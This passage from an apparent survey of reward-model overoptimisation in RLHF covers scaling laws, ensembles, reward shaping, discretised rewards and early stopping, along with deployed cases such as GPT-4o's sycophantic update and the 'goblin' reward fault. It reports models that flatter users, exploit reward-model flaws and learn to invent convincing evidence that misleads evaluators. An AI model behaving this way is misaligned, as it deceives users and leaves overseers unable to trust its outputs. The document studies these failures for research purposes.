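Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the law relating performance to data size that Gao and colleagues had not found. Their gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. The gold reward at that n grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

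They derive this law from a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. No policy within a KL divergence of K can then gain more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second part of the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws averages about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean. Under this model, a KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the dataset, because the comparisons can't support any gain from moving further. Growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40%, and doubling the dataset again raises it by less than 3%.

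The fits are good, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise-free labels and around 0.95 for labels with Bradley–Terry noise. But log M fits almost as well as √log M, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels are noisy. The dataset also grew by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. The theorem describes only how high the peak can be. It uses the best possible proxy, the expected gold reward given the data, and optimising that proxy never lowers the expected gold reward.

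Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that had more votes labelled the winner. They used its verdicts to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies on the proxies' verdicts using online DPO.

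At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score under the gold judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the peaks were 961 Elo points for the verdict-only judge and 803 for the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer that policy's best version to its final version about 85% of the time.

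An untrained reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of pairs compared with 83% for the trained judge, produced a policy that stood at 542 at the same step. With generative judges, as with the scores in earlier sections, accuracy on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to the trained policy. These results don't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

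### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble trains several reward models on the same comparisons, usually from different random seeds, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested them in 2023 with the gold-reward design, using five reward models per ensemble. One of their rules scored each response by the lowest of its five rewards, and another by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n, these rules practically eliminated overoptimisation, with or without random errors in a quarter of the labels. In PPO, they reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

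*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as in the final training on preferences, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Sometimes all the members made the same mistake, such as overrating answers written as lists, and the policy learned to exploit it.

The earlier maths example shows how shared errors limit the benefit of using several reward models. In that example, 5% of answers were correct, and the reward model overrated 1% of the wrong answers. Suppose five such models score every answer and we use the lowest score. If half of each model's overrated answers are common to all five and the rest are independent, the lowest score will still overrate the common half but almost none of the rest.

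| Chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer | n = 10 | n = 35 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 37% | 59% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Lowest of five, half the errors shared | 38% | 70% | 60% | 8% |
| Lowest of five, no errors shared | 40% | 83% | 99% | 100% |

The ensemble removes overoptimisation almost completely when the models' errors are independent. If they share errors, it raises the peak to 72% and moves it from n = 35 to n = 47, but performance still declines after the peak. Adding more models trained on the same labels would hardly help. If annotators preferred lists, every model fitted to their labels would learn to overrate lists.

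The ensemble that needs the least compute uses one reward model with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time the model scores a response. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, averaged four such scores and found no improvement over the ordinary reward on a benchmark of equally good answers. This is unsurprising because all four scores come from the same weights.

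WARM, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so running it takes no more compute than running one model. Averaging works because the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough that their average is also a usable reward model. In comparisons scored by an AI judge, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79% of the time. Averaging weights tends to remove what only one model has learned, such as the effect of a few mislabelled pairs, and to keep what all of them have learned. Because this includes any errors they share, WARM should delay overoptimisation without removing it, as an ensemble with shared errors does.

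### Bottlenecks and shaped rewards

In 2024, Miao and colleagues proposed InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. It compresses each response into a short, noisy code and computes the reward from the code alone. Training favours codes that predict people's choices and penalises any further information they carry about the text. This should remove details that matched a few labels by chance. Like the causal reward models discussed earlier, InfoRM can't remove a preference for length if annotators really did choose longer answers. It may be more useful for detecting overoptimisation, because Miao and colleagues found that responses from overoptimised policies tend to have unusual codes. Seeing these codes gives a developer a reason to stop before any new labels arrive.

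Reward shaping transforms the reward model's scores before they are used to train the policy. In 2025, Fu and colleagues proposed using σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)) as the reward, where σ is the logistic function and y₀ is a reference response. Raising a response's score from 3 to 6 points above the reference then adds less than 0.05 to the shaped reward, so training does little to push the policy towards extreme scores. They reported that the policy showed no reward hacking after two passes through the data.

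Shaping cannot change which response scores highest, so it has no effect on best-of-n. In the first section's three-response example, training at λ = 1 lowered average utility from 0.10 to −0.24. If the developer shapes the rewards relative to the first response and rescales λ so that the gap between the first two responses counts as much as before, average utility falls only to −0.10. But the worst response still has the highest reward, so a weaker penalty would still lead the policy to it.

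Clipping, a simpler form of shaping, limits the most extreme scores. Viswanathan and colleagues tested it on reward models with a planted flaw. In most of the training pairs, the preferred response followed the prompt's instructions correctly and the other did not. In the rest, both were equally correct and the label favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Clipping worked well when hedging decided 10% of the pairs, but at 20% the policy lost most of its ability to follow instructions. A developer who doesn't know how large a flaw is therefore can't predict whether clipping will work.

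### Discretised rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues trace part of the problem to reward models that give different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gives Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, while Jack Sock, who did not win, gets −18.8. Training on these scores would push a policy towards answering Djokovic rather than Farah.

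Their method scores each response four times with dropout and uses the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. It then groups responses whose true scores probably lie within a chosen margin of each other, and replaces each score with its group's rank, a whole number. Fang and colleagues also estimate a variance for each response, but theirs is meant to capture disagreement between people. The earlier finding that training needs variance in the reward still holds, but Viswanathan and colleagues argue that only variance between better and worse responses is useful.

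On the benchmark of equally good answers, grouping raised the share of equal pairs that Skywork V1 treated as equal from 42% to 53%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs that it ranked correctly from 99% to 97%. The trade-off was much less attractive for another reward model, GRM. Its share of equal pairs treated as equal rose from 41% to 79%, but its share of unequal pairs ranked correctly fell from 97% to 83%.

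In the test with planted hedging, policies trained on the original rewards first became better at following instructions and then worse. Discretised rewards largely preserved the improvement and reduced the hedging. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and measured three skills. By its own count, discretising helped in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. The results are less reassuring on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2 before training.

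| Reward model | Original, weak penalty | Discretised, weak penalty | Original, strong penalty | Discretised, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Discretising helped most with ArmoRM, where it prevented most of the collapse but still left the model worse than before training. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, one of three discretised runs failed and the average fell by 18 points, but the runs varied so much that the team counts this as no difference. Discretising limits the damage from a bad reward model more clearly than it improves results with a good one.

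The theory behind the method explains why. It assumes that true utility comes in distinct levels and that the reward model's errors are smaller than half the distance between levels, in which case suitable grouping removes the errors completely. A larger error moves a response into the wrong group, and the policy can exploit that error as before.

### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before the reward model's errors dominate, but it leaves those errors in place. Gao's formulas imply that a developer doesn't have to find the peak exactly. If x is the distance travelled divided by the distance to the peak, the share of the peak gain achieved is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

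| Distance relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

If these curves hold, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps most of the gain. The peak is hard to locate, though, because the learned reward keeps rising past it. A developer therefore needs some outside measurement during training, such as human comparisons of saved versions of the policy. These should include versions from early in training, because in the DPO experiments with weak penalties, someone who evaluated only after a full pass through the data would have missed the best model.

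### What a gold reward cannot show

The gold reward that falls during overoptimisation is itself a model's score. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reward models like the one Gao's team later used as gold correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were not used in training. This is close to the rate at which people agree with one another, but it was measured on ordinary responses, and overoptimisation produces unusual ones.

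An example from the paper by Gao and colleagues shows the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48, while best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55. On this prompt, the gold reward would record stronger optimisation as a small improvement. One riddle is not evidence about averages, but the design cannot detect this kind of error.

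Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model make optimisation look better than it is. Suppose true utility has a variance of 1 and the gold reward adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The proxy reproduces the gold reward, including its error, and adds another independent error with the same variance. If everything is normally distributed, best-of-100 sampling raises the proxy reward by 3.55, the gold reward by 2.66 and true utility by 1.77 on average. Without these assumptions about the errors, true utility could fall while the gold reward rises.

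Models with a common origin are likely to share errors. Gao's gold and proxy models all have the GPT-3 architecture, and in the study by Raychev and colleagues the gold judge, the proxies and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the gold model and the proxies, which reduces the risk. But their proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they can still acquire its errors.

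The design also leaves out disagreement between people. The gold model has a single reward function, and Gao's labels follow it without noise. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 study that compared human and simulated annotators, found overoptimisation with human labels and with AI labels that were deliberately varied and noisy, but not with labels from one consistent AI annotator. An experiment with perfectly consistent labels may therefore understate how early overoptimisation begins with human labels.

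AlpacaFarm and the summarisation study confirm with human judges that quality can rise and then fall as optimisation increases. They do not show whether human-judged quality peaks at the same point as gold reward, or whether a remedy that delays the fall in gold reward also delays the fall in human-judged quality. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they cover only a small part of what people want from an assistant.

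Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a different learned judge, with inconclusive results. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, all written by people, so its reliability on stories from an optimised policy is unknown. Human comparisons would test this directly. If the policy's best version beats its final version about 85% of the time, as the gold judge estimates, 50 comparisons would be enough to confirm that people prefer the earlier version.

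## Evidence from deployed assistants and real users

Most experiments on overoptimisation replace people with a gold reward. Deployed assistants have real users, who rate answers, compare models and complain. But developers usually change several things in one release, and outsiders learn only what developers publish, so the cause of a change in behaviour is often unclear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

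On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

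OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, which combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

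A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the training reward is a weighted average of a primary reward and a user reward. A flattering answer scores 1 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 2 higher on the user reward. The reference policy produces the flattering answer 20% of the time, and λ is 0.1.

| Weight on the user reward | Reward advantage of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
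|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 8% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 65% |

If two changes each added ten percentage points to the weight of the user reward, either one alone would leave flattery rarer than it was before training, but both together would make it the usual answer.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

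The user trial resembles the test of a finished policy described earlier, which needs no assumptions about coverage or the tails of the errors. Such a test can show that users prefer the new model, but here that preference was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. The trial also used thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal came from, so any bias towards agreeable answers in those ratings would have affected both training and the test.

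The case bears on all three open problems. Users in the trial and expert testers disagreed about the model, so OpenAI had to decide whose judgement to follow. It also acknowledged that with 500 million users a week, "a single default can't capture every preference". The prompts had also shifted. People were asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made this use a priority. The evidence of overoptimisation is less direct. User feedback looked good while the model got worse by OpenAI's own standards, but OpenAI had changed the reward rather than trained for longer against the same one. A badly weighted reward could explain the result without the rise and fall seen in the gold-reward experiments.

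The accounts don't show which change was responsible, because restoring the old model removed all the changes at once and OpenAI reported no training run that left out only the thumbs signal. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how often either version was sycophantic.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try models before release, and offer users a choice of personalities. Personalisation could help with differences in taste, but it would not help a user who prefers an assistant that agrees with everything.

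### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had linked sycophancy to preference data before the GPT-4o update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found annotators in Anthropic's comparison data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. As a result, optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

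Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training amplifies such a bias. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, whichever agreeing and correcting responses they compare, the fitted reward is log 1.5, or 0.41, higher for agreeing responses. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time at λ = 1, 36% at λ = 0.5 and 94% at λ = 0.1.

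Real rewards also vary within each group of responses. Training increases agreement exactly when the reference policy's agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/λ) than its correcting ones. When optimisation is weak (large λ), this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is strong (small λ), a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the effect.

A majority of votes for agreement isn't enough to create the bias. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction equals the average log-odds that annotators choose agreement. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes on 90% of the pairs but only 1% on the other 10%, where the correction is outstanding. Agreement gets 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so mild training would make the policy slightly less sycophantic.

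Shapira and colleagues suggest that amplification nearly disappears when the reference policy almost always agrees or almost always disagrees. This is true when optimisation is weak but can fail when it is strong. In the 60% example, a policy that agrees 1% of the time before training at λ = 0.1 agrees 37% of the time afterwards.

One study tested public reward models on factual questions, adding either a false suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. In best-of-n sampling, drawing more responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

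These results support the proposed mechanism, but the 30% to 40% figure is hard to interpret. The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so the figure does not imply that training increases sycophancy overall. A reward model that is poor at identifying correct answers might also score the false one higher on many prompts, even with no bias towards agreement. Scoring the same answers with the user's opinion removed would help to separate poor accuracy from bias.

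The paper also conjectures that people are more biased towards answers that agree with them when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, PRISM's scores and votes on public leaderboards all come from the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, collecting feedback from actual users would reduce the mismatch between annotators and users but increase sycophancy. A direct test would have prompt writers and other annotators judge the same answers.

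The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

λ·log(average of exp(r/λ) for agreeing responses ÷ average for correcting responses),

or zero if this is negative. In the 60% example, it is 0.41 for every λ. Shapira and colleagues prove that this keeps the policy as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF solution, but they did not train a model with it. In practice, the method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

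### When evaluators accept wrong answers

Annotators may also reward a false answer because they don't notice that it is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this mistake more common. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups could earn more by judging correctly, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

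The team used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public website that became Arena, and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions per task, before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
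|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose although correctness barely changed. With the second reward, readers chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators usually tried.

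In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's set-up. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models were never given the passages. The policy could not learn to find the right answer, and the reward model could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

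Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward, but used a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly from about 52%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again cut the passages short and withheld them from the reward model. The policy then learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning, but the fall in accuracy in the original set-up also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

 

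The replication covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that such cuts are common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents. That situation is realistic, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either choice. The study shows that training can raise approval without improving correctness when nobody checks the evidence, but its error rates are not estimates for ordinary RLHF.

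A better reward model wouldn't solve this problem. Let h be the reward that predicts human judgements perfectly. The error in the learned reward is then

r − u = (r − h) + (h − u).

More labels and better models reduce only the first term. If evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, 40% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of polished wrong answers, a perfect predictor of approval would rank the polished wrong answers first. In the programming task, the two easy tests correlated with human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements did with each other (0.59 against 0.63), so there was little room to make the proxy better at predicting human judgements. Reducing the second term requires better judgements, which evaluators might make if they had, for instance, more time or tools for checking claims.

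Later feedback can also help. In a human study of shopping assistants, *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one whose training feedback took simulated consequences into account. Users of the first model were slightly more satisfied at the time, but their satisfaction then dropped significantly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise found that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%, but that in a marketplace test it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured. These included empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Both results fit OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

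### Leaderboards as a training target

Developers can also optimise against user feedback from public leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though voters there do not know which models they are comparing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model. Collecting more votes on the chosen version would remove this error, but not the advantage of choosing the version that best suits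 Arena's voters.

Companies can also train on data from the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data can improve results on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, by up to 112%, which would raise a score from 20% to 42%. The paper attributes such gains to overfitting to the site rather than better general quality. The number of private versions Meta tested doesn't measure how far selection raised Llama 4's ranking.

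### What OpenAI has measured since

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

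The trial results are useful because they come from real conversations, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. The sycophancy score is also a proxy. If OpenAI used similar scorers in training and testing, a policy could learn kinds of flattery that neither scorer detects.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added tests for emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its intended behaviour. The experts helped set a standard that users' ratings alone might not reflect.

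OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest account of a faulty reward in a deployed model, though it concerns a much less serious habit, the models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, an optional conversational style. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

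OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. It had also reused model outputs as examples for later training, which could spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it began training before OpenAI found the cause and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not be enough if its effects remain in the training data. OpenAI also filtered out examples containing the creature words.

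The evidence about cause is stronger here than in the sycophancy case, because OpenAI examined the reward directly and tracked the behaviour during training. However, OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, so the case shows how a reward can fail but not that preference learning was the cause. The widely reported agent incidents of 2026 also do not by themselves show that rewards learned from preferences failed.
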